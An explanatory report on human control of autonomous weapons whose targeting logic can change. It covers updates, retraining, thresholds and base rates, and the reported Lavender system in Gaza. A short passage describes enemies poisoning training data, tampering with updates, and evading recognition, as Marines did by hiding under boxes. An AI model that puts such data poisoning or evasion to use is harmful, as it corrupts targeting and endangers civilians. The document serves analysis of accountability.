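# Human control of AI weapons whose decision logic can be changed

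## What do meaningful human control and adjustable decision logic mean?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Many such weapons run on software that their makers and users can keep changing long after the weapon has entered service.

An invented case shows the difficulty. An army buys a loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It carries a recognition model, a program trained on thousands of images to tell armoured vehicles from everything else. The army's engineers test the munition, its lawyers review the results, and a general approves it for use against tanks. Seven months later, a unit launches one. It has the same airframe, warhead and inventory name, but the supplier has replaced the recognition model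 with a newer one that is better at finding tanks under camouflage netting. The newer model also rates certain tractors as likely tanks, but nobody in the army knows this. The munition destroys a tractor and kills the driver.

The unit's officers chose the area and the time, and they meant to hit tanks. It is harder to say whether they controlled the weapon, because its targeting logic had changed since the army tested and approved it. Can people still control such a weapon and answer for what it does?

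### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Autonomy in this sense does not require AI. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that, after activation, sensors measure things such as heat, shape, speed or radar reflection, and the weapon strikes when those measurements match a generalised "target profile". Landmines, some loitering munitions and the guns that defend warships against missiles work this way. One of those guns, the US Navy's Phalanx, entered service in 1980. Sari (2026) notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* that it searches, tracks and fires with no input from an operator during the engagement. A missile that steers itself to a specific vehicle chosen by a pilot is not autonomous in this sense, because a person selected the target. The user of an autonomous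 weapon may know the target profile well but not know which object will match it, or exactly when and where.

A decision-support system is software that proposes or ranks targets but leaves a person to decide whether to attack. *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), gives the example of a computer vision program that draws an operator's attention to notable objects but cannot act on them. According to Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, autonomous weapons differ legally because they apply force themselves, so the rules on weapons govern them.

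Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons can be very similar in practice. *Filling the Empty Box* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2019) adapts a five-level scale from the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At level one, a person selects the target and starts the attack. At level two, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At level three, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At level four, the program selects and attacks while a person watches and can abort. At level five, nobody is involved after activation. Decision support ends at level three, but the same recognition model could be used at level three or level five. If a software setting determines whether the system waits for approval, changing that setting turns a decision-support system into part of an autonomous weapon.

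### The characterisation of September 2026

On 4 September 2026, states adopted a shared definition of autonomous weapons by consensus in a Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva. The group meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty with 128 parties. It defines such a weapon as a "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that must be able to identify, select and engage a target with deadly effect without intervention by a human operator. The definition is not yet part of any treaty. At the CCW's review conference in November, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026).

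The word "combination" is important for weapons whose software changes. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), in its draft of 18 December 2025, had used the phrase "functionally integrated combination". Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk!, explains that the older phrase covered a component only if the weapon needed it to work. A missile battery may receive data from a military weather station, but it can fire without them, so the station was not part of the weapon. The group's chair maintained that the new phrase means the same as the old. Sari doubts this. In a network of sensors, computers and launchers, one node may spot a candidate target, another may validate it and a third may fire, and these roles can change with the circumstances. The combination that counts as the weapon can therefore change too, and may be impossible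 to determine in advance.

A loose definition covers a recognition model that runs on a distant server, which a narrower one might miss. But it also makes it harder for an army to list, on the day of approval, the parts it is approving. Sari adds that equipment that is not itself a weapon might need legal review merely because it could feed a targeting process, and that it is unclear whether states intended this.

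In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026), the ICRC called the characterisation in the draft that preceded the September session workable and urged states not to weaken it. It wanted other parts of the draft strengthened, objecting that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people and no longer limited other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships.

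### Three rules of humanitarian law

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places duties on people and states, who cannot transfer them to a machine. Three of its rules come up often in the debate about autonomous weapons.

Distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A gunner may fire at an enemy tank but not at the bus behind it that is carrying villagers away. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. For example, destroying one parked army lorry does not justify a blast that will probably kill dozens of people in the market around it. Precautions in attack require attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, spare civilians and call off the attack if the facts turn out differently. A drone pilot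 who sees children walk up to the target must break off the attack if there is still time.

All three depend on circumstances, which change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army borrows to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a lawful target only while the army uses it that way, but a target profile based on its shape will still match it afterwards. A tank's status doesn't change in this way, which is why the ICRC wants to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature.

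Lawyers disagree about when the user of an autonomous weapon has to make these judgements. In the ICRC's view, the attack begins at activation, so the commander must be satisfied at that moment that every strike the weapon might carry out, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. Sari argues that the duty to verify a target applies to the specific person or object the weapon is about to hit. No one knows at activation who or what that will be, so part of the duty cannot be fulfilled until the weapon has found something to strike.

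In the tractor case, the commander has to take the new recognition model into account whether the ICRC or Sari is right. If the ICRC is right, the commander has to forecast the weapon's behaviour, and a forecast based on the old model is of little use once the supplier has installed a new one. If Sari is right, the software does some of the verification after launch, and the supplier has replaced the part that does it.

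### "Meaningful human control" and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

"Meaningful human control", the best-known phrase in the debate, came from Article 36, a British campaign group named after the article of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether using a new weapon would be unlawful. In April 2013 the group published a paper on British policy towards autonomous weapons, the first in a series, arguing that the law requires meaningful human control over individual attacks. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit the group with putting the idea at the centre of the discussion. Several governments took an immediate interest in it, which they had not done with calls for a ban. The phrase was easy to understand and vague enough for opposing sides to accept, and it let diplomats avoid the dispute over where automation ends and autonomy begins.

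A fuller account followed in a briefing for the Geneva talks of April 2016. Roff and Moyes, in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), start from two premises. People broadly regard it as unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control at all. And a person who presses "fire" because a computer has signalled, without understanding what is going on, does not control the weapon in any substantive sense. From there they arrive at four elements:

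- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that a user can find out why it acted as it did.
- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, about how the technology works and about the setting in which it will operate.
- A person acts while the information is still current, and timely intervention remains possible. Depending on the weapon, "timely" could mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another system might do the intervening.
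- Identifiable people are accountable, to a certain standard, for what they set in motion or failed to stop.

Roff and Moyes (Moyes was then managing partner of Article 36) argue that meaningful human control must apply to each individual attack, so a weapon should not move from one attack to the next unless a human orders it to. They worry that armies will stretch the word "attack" to cover long operations over wide areas, in which the commander would know very little about what the weapon will encounter. They concede that the law does not fix how large an attack may be, and that how much control is enough will be a political decision.

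They also wrote that if the user's goal changes, control requires that the system follow the new goal and that the user be able to see that it has. In the tractor case, the goal stayed the same, but the supplier's new model moved the system away from it. The same requirement seems to apply, and nothing in the case met it.

Critics have asked from the start what control looks like and where the threshold for "meaningful" lies. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* raises both questions. Amoroso and Tamburrini called the requirement "little more than an empty box" in 2019, and the range of interpretations supports them. They attribute to the Netherlands an approach that lets commanders exercise control while planning the operation. Human Rights Watch (2025) insists on control at the time of the attack rather than long before it. A loitering munition that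 circles for hours could meet the Dutch standard but not Human Rights Watch's. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require the two highest levels of human control on their scale by default, with exceptions for purely defensive systems, for example. They treat loitering and learned decision-making as reasons to keep control near the top of the scale.

The versions share enough to give a working definition. Meaningful human control requires people to keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough power over it, to direct its use of force and answer for the result.

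The United States prefers the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and its policy calls for weapons that let commanders and operators exercise that judgment. *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies*, which the United States submitted to the Geneva group in 2018, argues that the key issue is whether machines help carry out the intentions of the people who command and operate them. A weapon that does what its commander intends lets a commander who means to obey the law do so. In a 2024 submission to the UN, the United States added that the law is concerned with how people use a weapon and what they expect it to do, not with how sophisticated the machine is. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*, the United States has also consistently opposed any fixed threshold of control as arbitrary.

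This argument has some merit. A person can have the power to stop a weapon and use it badly, and Roff and Moyes's second premise is really a complaint about missing judgement. But a commander can exercise judgement once, before launch, and then be unable to control the weapon, whereas "control" at least suggests a power that lasts. *Command Responsibility* (2021), a law article on the definition of "meaningful human control", describes how states might later claim to have agreed to different things. The United States could read the phrase as a duty to make weapons carry out the commander's intent, while more hesitant states could read it as direct human control over every possible action of the weapon. This ambiguity helps diplomats reach agreement but makes the phrase a poor legal obligation.

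When a weapon's software can change, governments that emphasise human judgement and those that emphasise human control probably agree more about what the problem is than about how to fix it. Nobody intended to hit the tractor, so the munition failed the American test as well. A government that emphasises judgement would look first to testing and training, so that the commander's expectations match the weapon again. One that emphasises control would also want somebody to be able to intervene after launch.

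The Geneva drafts use the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* lists Australia, Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom among its supporters, and records that Austria and Belgium also supported it but would have preferred the stronger "meaningful". The Lieber Institute reports that over 70 states backed a binding standard in one wording or the other at the March 2026 session.

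### Decision logic, and what makes it adjustable

Decision logic is everything in the software that turns sensor data into a choice of target or a decision to fire. It includes written rules, thresholds and learned weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Sari reports the usual assumption that an autonomous weapon compares sensor data with a target profile set by people, rather than defining its own set of targets. The decision logic contains both the profile and the method of comparison, and the method can change even when the army's written description of the profile is still "tanks".

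Let *s(x)* be the score, between 0 and 1, that the recognition model gives to an object *x*, and let *t* be the threshold above which the system treats an object as a target. The munition attacks *x* if *s(x)* > *t* and *x* also satisfies the written rules, for example that it lies inside a certain box on the map. The objects that pass both tests make up the set of things the weapon would strike, which is what matters to people on the ground.

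Suppose the army sets *t* at 0.90. The original model scores a tank under netting at 0.88 and a tractor at 0.62, so the munition attacks neither. An officer who wants to miss fewer tanks could lower the threshold to 0.85, and the munition would then attack the tank but not the tractor. Suppose the supplier instead installs a model that scores the tank at 0.95 and the tractor at 0.91. The munition would now attack both, but someone who checked only the settings would not notice the change, because the threshold is still 0.90 and the rules are the same.

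Decision logic is adjustable if its weights, threshold or rules can change after the weapon has passed its tests, whether people change them or the system learns while in use. The December 2025 *Rolling text* addressed these two cases in separate clauses, one against systems that significantly modify their own mission parameters without human intervention and one on the review of significant modifications. A munition with a replaceable model is highly adjustable, while a pressure-plate landmine is autonomous but not adjustable.

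Three groups shape what such a weapon does. Developers choose the training data, build the model and prepare new versions. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon, against what kind of target, where and for how long. Operators enter the settings, activate the weapon and, where the design allows it, watch it and call it off. Roff and Moyes would put primary accountability on the people whose actions most directly tie the process together, and would extend it to the organisations that produce the technology. In the tractor case, the commander and the operator chose the battlefield without knowing that the developers had changed the weapon's logic.

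## How can a weapon's decision logic change, and who can change it?

The supplier in the tractor case replaced one recognition model with a newer one. People can also change a weapon's settings, rewrite its rules or swap in a different company's model. A weapon could in principle keep learning on its own, and an enemy could tamper with it. Changes to settings usually get the most supervision and enemy tampering gets none. This ranking is rough, because an operator who lowers a threshold alone has less oversight than a laboratory that spends a week retraining a model.

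### Mission settings and thresholds

Settings are the values that a weapon's makers let its users change, such as the search area, the time limit, the permitted types of target and the threshold. Changing a setting does not alter the weapon's code or learned weights. An operator or mission planner can do it in minutes from a control screen or a mission file. In *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, an article for the Australian Army's research centre, West, Keene and colleagues suggest that a unit might raise a system's sensitivity to enemy forces when the risk is higher. They want users to have this freedom. If a drone jammer accepts only factory settings and the enemy's drones move to another frequency, the jammer is useless until the manufacturer changes those settings.

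A small change of threshold requires no retraining, but it can have a large effect because most of what a weapon's sensors pick up is not a target. Suppose 10,000 vehicles pass through an area and 100 of them are military. A strict setting finds 80% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,900, which makes 80 correct flags and about 10 wrong ones. If someone then chooses a looser setting that finds 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, there are 95 correct flags and 99 wrong ones. The looser setting finds 15 more military vehicles but makes about 89 more mistakes, nearly six for each extra military vehicle found.

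The general formula is short. Let *π* be the share of vehicles that are military, *h* the share of those that the system finds, and *f* the share of the other vehicles that it wrongly flags. The fraction of flagged vehicles that really are military is then

*πh* / (*πh* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

This comes to 89% for the strict setting and 49% for the loose one. When targets are rare, 1 − *π* is far larger than *π*, so a small rise in *f* outweighs a large rise in *h*. An officer who is told, correctly, that the new setting finds 95% of targets and wrongly flags only 1% of civilian vehicles could still be surprised to learn that half the flagged vehicles are civilian. In a decision-support system, a person would have to catch those 99 mistakes among 194 proposals, while an autonomous weapon would have nobody to catch them.

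Armed forces have changed settings of this kind during wars. A reliable record of these changes needs a log that shows who changed the value, when, and what it was before. West and colleagues call for changes to be "bounded" and "auditable", and made by authorised users. They also found that Australian doctrine gives units in the field no authority or process for changing an autonomous system's settings, so a unit that wants to change them has to improvise.

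### Hand-written rules

Programmers write some decision logic as explicit instructions. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, describes automatic systems that follow a series of "if-then" rules and cannot handle situations their rules don't cover. For example, a rule might be that if an object is outside a box on the map, the weapon does not attack it. To change such a rule, programmers edit the code, test it and send out a new version. Editing may take an hour, but testing and distribution usually take much longer.

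Editing a weapon's code can leave a clearer record than any other way of changing the weapon, since anyone with access to the code can compare the old and new versions line by line. But a short edit can still have a large effect. Suppose a programmer adds a line that lets a munition keep chasing a tank it has locked onto, even if the tank leaves the area in which the munition may strike. A lawyer could read and understand that line in a minute, but it removes the area limit, which the lawyer may have relied on when approving the munition.

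Armed forces already update systems that are on deployment. Electronic-warfare aircraft carry libraries of enemy radar signatures, and West and colleagues point to an Australian unit that routinely sends new libraries to deployed aircraft. Warships also now get new software at sea. In April 2026 Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who runs the US Navy office responsible for ships' combat systems, said the Navy had found a gap in its defences against drones and sent a new capability to ships already on deployment. *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Dickinson credited automated testing and virtualised systems, which quickly show his office whether an update is ready. Because the adjustments he described included tactics as well as software, his account is good evidence that combat systems can be changed quickly under supervision,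 but weaker evidence about changes to the rules that select targets.

### Offline retraining and software updates

In offline learning, all training happens before release, and the model then stays fixed until people install a new version. Retraining, which changes the model's learned weights, is the best documented way of changing recognition software in military use, and much of the evidence comes from Ukraine.

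In mid-2022, Russian troops began using camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on small Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. According to West and colleagues, Ukrainian soldiers worked with volunteer programmers to retrain the model on new pictures of the camouflage, and the drones in the field had a software patch within days. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes frequent retraining against decoys and camouflage as a general trend. Ukrainian firms prefer small models trained on small sets of images, partly because they can retrain them quickly and run them on cheap chips. The study also covers Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles. When a new type of drone appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings,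 and then upgrades every station remotely. Air defence crews use Zvook's alerts to decide when to switch on their radars, though Zvook doesn't fire at anything itself.

The US Navy has sped up the same cycle for the underwater drones that look for mines. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* reports that the Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, cut the time for a model update from six months to a few days during an autumn 2023 exercise. *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the Navy awarded Domino Data Lab, an AI company in San Francisco, a contract worth up to $99.7 million to expand this work. Domino's software also lets the Navy monitor how its models perform in the field, identify failures and send out corrections. These models find mines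 and do not attack people, but the retraining cycle is not specific to mines.

Many people take part in such an update, some of them far from the weapon. A soldier in one country may label the image that changes what another country's drone recognises. In a British experiment with allied forces, a drone pilot from the Irish Guards called labelling the pictures "a mammoth task" (British Army, *Strength in swarms*). Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs holds more than 5 million annotated frames from the battlefield. In September 2026 it agreed to let British companies train models on them inside a secure perimeter, without downloading the pictures (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Ukraine also built a separate data room with the American company Palantir. Defense Mirror's *Ukrainian MoD, Palantir Tech Developing Drone Detection Models Using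 Russian War Data* says that its data improve autonomous interceptor drones.

West and colleagues want the Australian Army's own specialists to be able to prepare, check and distribute an update in the field within 24 to 72 hours. Updates now typically go through the manufacturer or the procurement system, and changing a model can trigger several stages of certification. Under the proposal, specialists could make changes within limits approved in advance, without full recertification each time. This would not settle whether the law requires a new review.

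The record of retraining is harder to use than the record of an edited rule. Engineers who compare the old and new weights will see a very long list of slightly different numbers, so to learn anything useful they also need the version history, the training images and the test results. West and colleagues warn that the improvised Ukrainian approach can bypass quality control and leave different drones with different configurations. Two drones of the same type, launched by neighbouring units, could then classify the same tractor differently.

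### Why retraining can help with new targets and hurt with old ones

A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs that score above its threshold from those that score below. Retraining moves the boundary in many small steps. Engineers collect new images, and people label each one "tank" or "not a tank". The model scores every image, and a formula called the loss, *L*, measures how far the scores are from the labels. For each weight *w*, the training program calculates whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, and adjusts it accordingly:

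*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *η* × ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is a small number that sets the step size. The program repeats this step thousands of times, and then the engineers freeze the weights and install the new version.

The same weights produce every object's score, so a training step that raises the score of a tank under netting also shifts the scores of things nobody was thinking about. An invented model with two weights shows what can go wrong. It marks each object out of 10 for how clearly a gun barrel shows (*G*) and how ragged its outline looks (*R*). The old score is 2*G* + 0*R*, so raggedness doesn't count, and anything above 10 is a target. This model misses tanks under netting and mistakes lorries carrying pipes for tanks. The engineers retrain it on pictures of netted tanks and pipe lorries, and the score becomes *G* + *R*.

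| Object | *G* | *R* | Old score | New score | In the retraining images? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank under netting | 4 | 8 | 8 (missed) | 12 (attacked) | Yes |
| Lorry carrying pipes | 6 | 1 | 12 (attacked) | 7 (ignored) | Yes |
| Tank in the open, gun partly hidden | 7 | 1 | 14 (attacked) | 8 (missed) | No |
| Tractor loaded with branches | 2 | 9 | 4 (ignored) | 11 (attacked) | No |

On a graph of *G* against *R*, the old boundary is the line *G* = 5 and the new one is the sloping line *G* + *R* = 10. Netted tanks are now on the target side, but so are loaded tractors, and some ordinary tanks are no longer there. If the engineers test the new model only on the kinds of object they retrained it for, they will see two improvements and no losses. Real models have far more weights and a boundary too complicated to draw, but they share weights between objects in the same way. Researchers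 call a severe loss of earlier accuracy "catastrophic forgetting".

Engineers can reduce the damage by mixing old images into the new batch, so that a training step that worsens the model's answers on the old images increases the loss. They can also keep a separate set of images for testing. CSIS describes one that the Avengers team built, which might show a particular tank in different colours, hidden in bushes or under an anti-drone net. Testing on a set like that would probably reveal the missed tank in the table, but it would reveal the tractor error only if someone had thought to include tractors loaded with branches.

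Repeated tuning can also make a weapon worse in conditions it was originally trained for. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate Europe. Each round of adjustments fits it more closely to European conditions, and its performance suffers in places that were in its original training data but never in its field tests. An army that retrains its drones every week for one front and then sends them to another would probably face the same problem.

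### Replacing a supplier's general-purpose model

A company trains a general-purpose model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, for many uses. An army may adapt the model or only give it instructions, for example to read intelligence reports and rank possible targets. When the supplier releases a successor, all the learned weights may change at once, and the army's old instructions and thresholds may no longer suit the new model, as happened with the munition.

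The supplier replaces the language model with a new version, and its reasons may have nothing to do with war. Engineers who retrain a tank recogniser know which mistakes they were trying to fix, but a company that improves a language model for programmers and office workers may never have looked at how the new version ranks targets. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the new version can reach every user within hours. On a closed military network, somebody has to install it. The army's record of the change may be a version name and some release notes, without the training data. The contract determines whether the army can refuse or postpone the new version.

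Simmons-Edler and colleagues list several systems of this type in their survey of public information from 2019 to 2024. Scale AI's Defense Llama, which they list for command, targeting and writing reports, had reached the demonstration stage, as had the Chinese military's ChatBIT. The survey includes no case of an armed force replacing one such model with another inside a targeting system. West and colleagues want armies to replace recognition software routinely. They argue that AI methods improve so fast that armies should expect better ones to overtake their current models, and should keep a store of tested alternatives that units can install. That would return the choice of model to the military, if the army has people who can test the alternatives.

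### Online learning in the field

With online learning, a system keeps learning while it is in use, so its behaviour changes without a new release. Hua explains that reinforcement learning merges training with use. The system tries different actions and adjusts its parameters according to the results. The adjustment could take seconds. No one would have to approve it, and the only record would be whatever the weapon stored and was able to send back. Ten munitions that were identical when they left the factory could each have a different version of the decision logic by the end of the month.

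Hua illustrates what the method can achieve with AlphaGo Zero, a program by the AI company DeepMind that became better than any human at the board game Go by playing against itself. Losing a game harms no one, and the program always receives the correct result. A weapon would make its trials on real people, and information about what it hit is often unavailable afterwards. A loitering munition also destroys itself on its first attempt, so anything learned from it would have to be used in another munition.

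Online learning in weapons is still mostly a prospect. West and colleagues call adaptation during contact with the enemy "unrealistic with current technology" and focus on changes between engagements. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found in June 2025 that drones with machine learning still needed people to modify and retrain their models for new environments. CSIS writes that reinforcement learning lets a system refine its responses after each operation, but that the technology used on the Ukrainian front was limited to basic recognition and tracking.

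AI on drones has spread since then. *Both Russia and Ukraine are using AI-powered drones on the battlefield* (Kakissis, October 2026) describes a Ukrainian company that once made pet cameras and now fits attack drones with image recognition. The Institute for the Study of War relayed reports from May 2025 of Russian swarm drones that select their own targets and need no operator to authorise the strike. Recognising images and choosing targets without a person are different abilities from learning during use, and a drone can do both with a model that never changes in flight.

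Companies are working on methods between offline and online learning. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports that two firms, Scaleout and AI Verse, have partnered to keep improving counter-drone models in the field. They plan to use federated learning, in which each site trains its own copy of a model and shares the resulting changes without sending its raw footage. Federated learning can leave people in charge of each release, although the headline suggests a weapon that teaches itself. An industry interview, TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection not assuming more connectivity*, describes a process with this kind of human control, which amounts to offline learning done close to the front. Software picks out the most useful frames, a person labels them, and the model is trained locally and tested against a benchmark. The new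 version can then run alongside the old one in "shadow mode", where its output has no effect, until an operator approves it.

If true online learning arrives, developers could limit in advance what a weapon may learn. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, which does not represent the organisation's position, argues that humans control such a weapon because they write its learning process. One reader objected that nobody could anticipate what the machine would learn. The writer replied that developers would have to restrict the weapon to behaviour they could guarantee to be lawful, but did not settle whether they must foresee every possible change or only keep the results within acceptable limits. Even the looser requirement is hard to meet for a munition that learns to recognise tanks. Developers can easily enforce a fixed map boundary, but to ensure that the weapon never learns to mistake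 a tractor for a tank, they would have to solve the recognition problem they wanted it to solve by learning.

### Tampering by an enemy

An enemy might try to corrupt the data that developers train a model on, alter an update on its way to the weapon, or change the settings of a weapon it has captured, so tampering can affect any part of the decision logic. It could take effect at once or go unnoticed for months, and a competent attacker would try to leave no record or a false one. Fast updates make protection harder because every person who labels images and every link that carries a new model is another possible target.

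Some precautions are publicly documented. CSIS reports that Ukrainian developers encrypt the software on their drones, mainly to stop Russia from copying it. It also reports that the operator of one widely used targeting module must enter a PIN before each mission, so that anyone who captures the drone cannot use its targeting function. The process described in the TechRadar interview requires sites to secure, validate and audit the model updates they exchange. An army that found an enemy's changes in its own weapons would have good reason to keep them secret, so published cases are a poor guide to how often enemies make such changes.

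### When the surroundings change and the software does not

A model learns statistical patterns from its training images, and those patterns may not hold elsewhere. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use "brittleness" to mean the rapid fall in an AI system's performance under conditions outside its training data, even when a person would consider the differences irrelevant. In one of their examples, a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. The model may have relied on the contrast between metal and leaves without anyone realising.

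CSIS recounts that early in the war, the Avengers team in Ukraine trained its models on footage from fixed cameras along main roads, where Russian columns were passing. After the Russians withdrew from the north, the fighting moved away from those roads and the models became less useful, because drone footage showed vehicles at different angles, sizes and resolutions. The sea poses similar problems. The US Navy's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals, states that recognition gets worse in coastal waters because marine life clutters the picture. Domino's chief operating officer told Stone that underwater drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic would need retraining before they could look for Iranian ones in the Strait of Hormuz.

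An enemy can deliberately cause the same failure without changing the software. West and colleagues recount an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting or hiding under cardboard boxes. The system did not recognise them as human because its training data contained no people behaving like that.

A model's results can get worse when the mix of traffic changes, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose the army in the threshold example keeps the strict setting, but most of the enemy's forces leave and only 10 of the next 10,000 vehicles are military. The system finds 8 of them and still wrongly flags about 10 others, so most of its flags are now mistakes. Or suppose the 100 military vehicles stay, but harvest begins and the roads fill with loaded farm machinery, which raises the rate of wrong flags from 0.1% to 1%. The system then flags 80 vehicles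 correctly and 99 wrongly. In both cases, an engineer inspecting the weapon would find the approved software and settings, and no changes in the log.

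## What has happened when armed forces changed targeting software in use?

The best-documented case is Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system that, according to soldiers who used it, rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. Almost everything known about how officers adjusted it comes from anonymous soldiers, and the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject their account.

### How Lavender scored people

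Abraham (2024) revealed the program in *‘Lavender’*, an April 2024 article in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, has a copy.

The computer scientist Rainer Rehak explains the likely method in an interview, *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026). Developers start with a small group of people whom the military has confirmed as militants. Everyone else in Gaza is unlabelled, so the remaining data mixes civilians with unidentified militants. The program searches for patterns that the confirmed militants share in their phone use, movements, payments and social ties. It then scores every resident from 1 to 100 on how closely they match those patterns. Officers choose a threshold, and people who score above it become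 potential targets.

With this method, called positive-unlabelled learning, the developers have no list of confirmed civilians, so they can't measure directly from the training data how many civilians score above a given threshold. Somebody has to check names by hand to find out.

The strongest evidence that such a tool exists comes from an Israeli officer who spoke on the record. In February 2023, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for the Israeli military, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch (2024) believes this was either Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. Abraham obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the unit's data science chief said that his staff ranked the results and set the threshold, and that people made the final decisions.

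### What officers said they changed

Abraham's sources said that Lavender was only an auxiliary tool when the war began in October 2023. About two weeks later, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that the program had classified 90% of them correctly. The army then authorised sweeping use of its lists. From that point, the sources said, officers were expected to treat Lavender's classifications much like orders and did not have to look at the intelligence behind them.

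The threshold for attack also changed. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days when targets ran out, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At its peak the system marked 37,000 people, but B. said the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. A broad definition added many police officers and civil defence workers to the list.

B. blamed pressure from superiors, recalling that they shouted for more targets. A later account of a cabinet meeting fits this. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a fierce critique of the campaign, cites a report in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth about the war's first 48 hours. According to the report, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it wasn't 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the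 army did not have 5,000 approved targets.

Another source, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender, objected that the team had used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, such as civil defence workers, in the training data. If the program learns from data that labels civil defence workers as confirmed militants, it will also give higher scores to other civilians who use their phones in similar ways, whatever threshold the officers choose.

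Human checking had shrunk by then, according to B., who spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked only that the target was a man. That check would not reveal that a militant had given his phone to his son or brother. B. also said that the number of civilian deaths permitted for each junior militant was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, and later rose again.

### What the 90% figure means

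The Lieber Institute points out that a 10% error rate on 37,000 names would mean the program may have misidentified thousands of civilians. Ten percent of 37,000 is 3,700, but the error rate may not apply to those 37,000 names.

The accuracy figure applies to the threshold in force when the staff drew their sample. Suppose 20,000 people scored above that threshold and 90% of them were militants, so the list wrongly included 2,000 people. Officers then lower the threshold and add 10,000 people, of whom only 60% are militants, so another 4,000 are wrongly included. The list has grown by half, but the number of people wrongly on it has tripled. Overall accuracy has fallen to 80%, though an officer relying on the earlier sample would still think it was 90%.

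These numbers are invented, and nobody outside the Israeli military knows the real ones. If the sample was random, sampling error matters much less than the threshold, because 90% accuracy in a sample of 300 names would put the true figure between about 87% and 93%. What the staff counted as correct is also unclear. Abraham describes the sample as a test of "affiliation with Hamas", and if the staff used the same loose definition as the training team, they could have counted a civil defence worker as a success. The number of deaths can't be calculated from any of this, because the army did not necessarily strike everyone it marked.

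Abraham's sources did not describe a second sample at a lower threshold. They also disagreed about how long the practice lasted. One officer said the mass bombing of junior militants stopped after the first week or two, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came about two weeks into the war. Another said that a few weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza, the list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked.

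### The Israeli military's reply

The IDF responded in April 2024 that Lavender "is not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and that it assesses the expected civilian harm from each strike.

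That June the IDF published a longer statement, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024), which it last updated on 19 October 2026. According to the statement, an analyst must identify the target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve it, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. It says nobody may treat a person as a target solely because they appear in Lavender. The IDF also argues that such tools reduce mistakes by helping analysts find relevant information.

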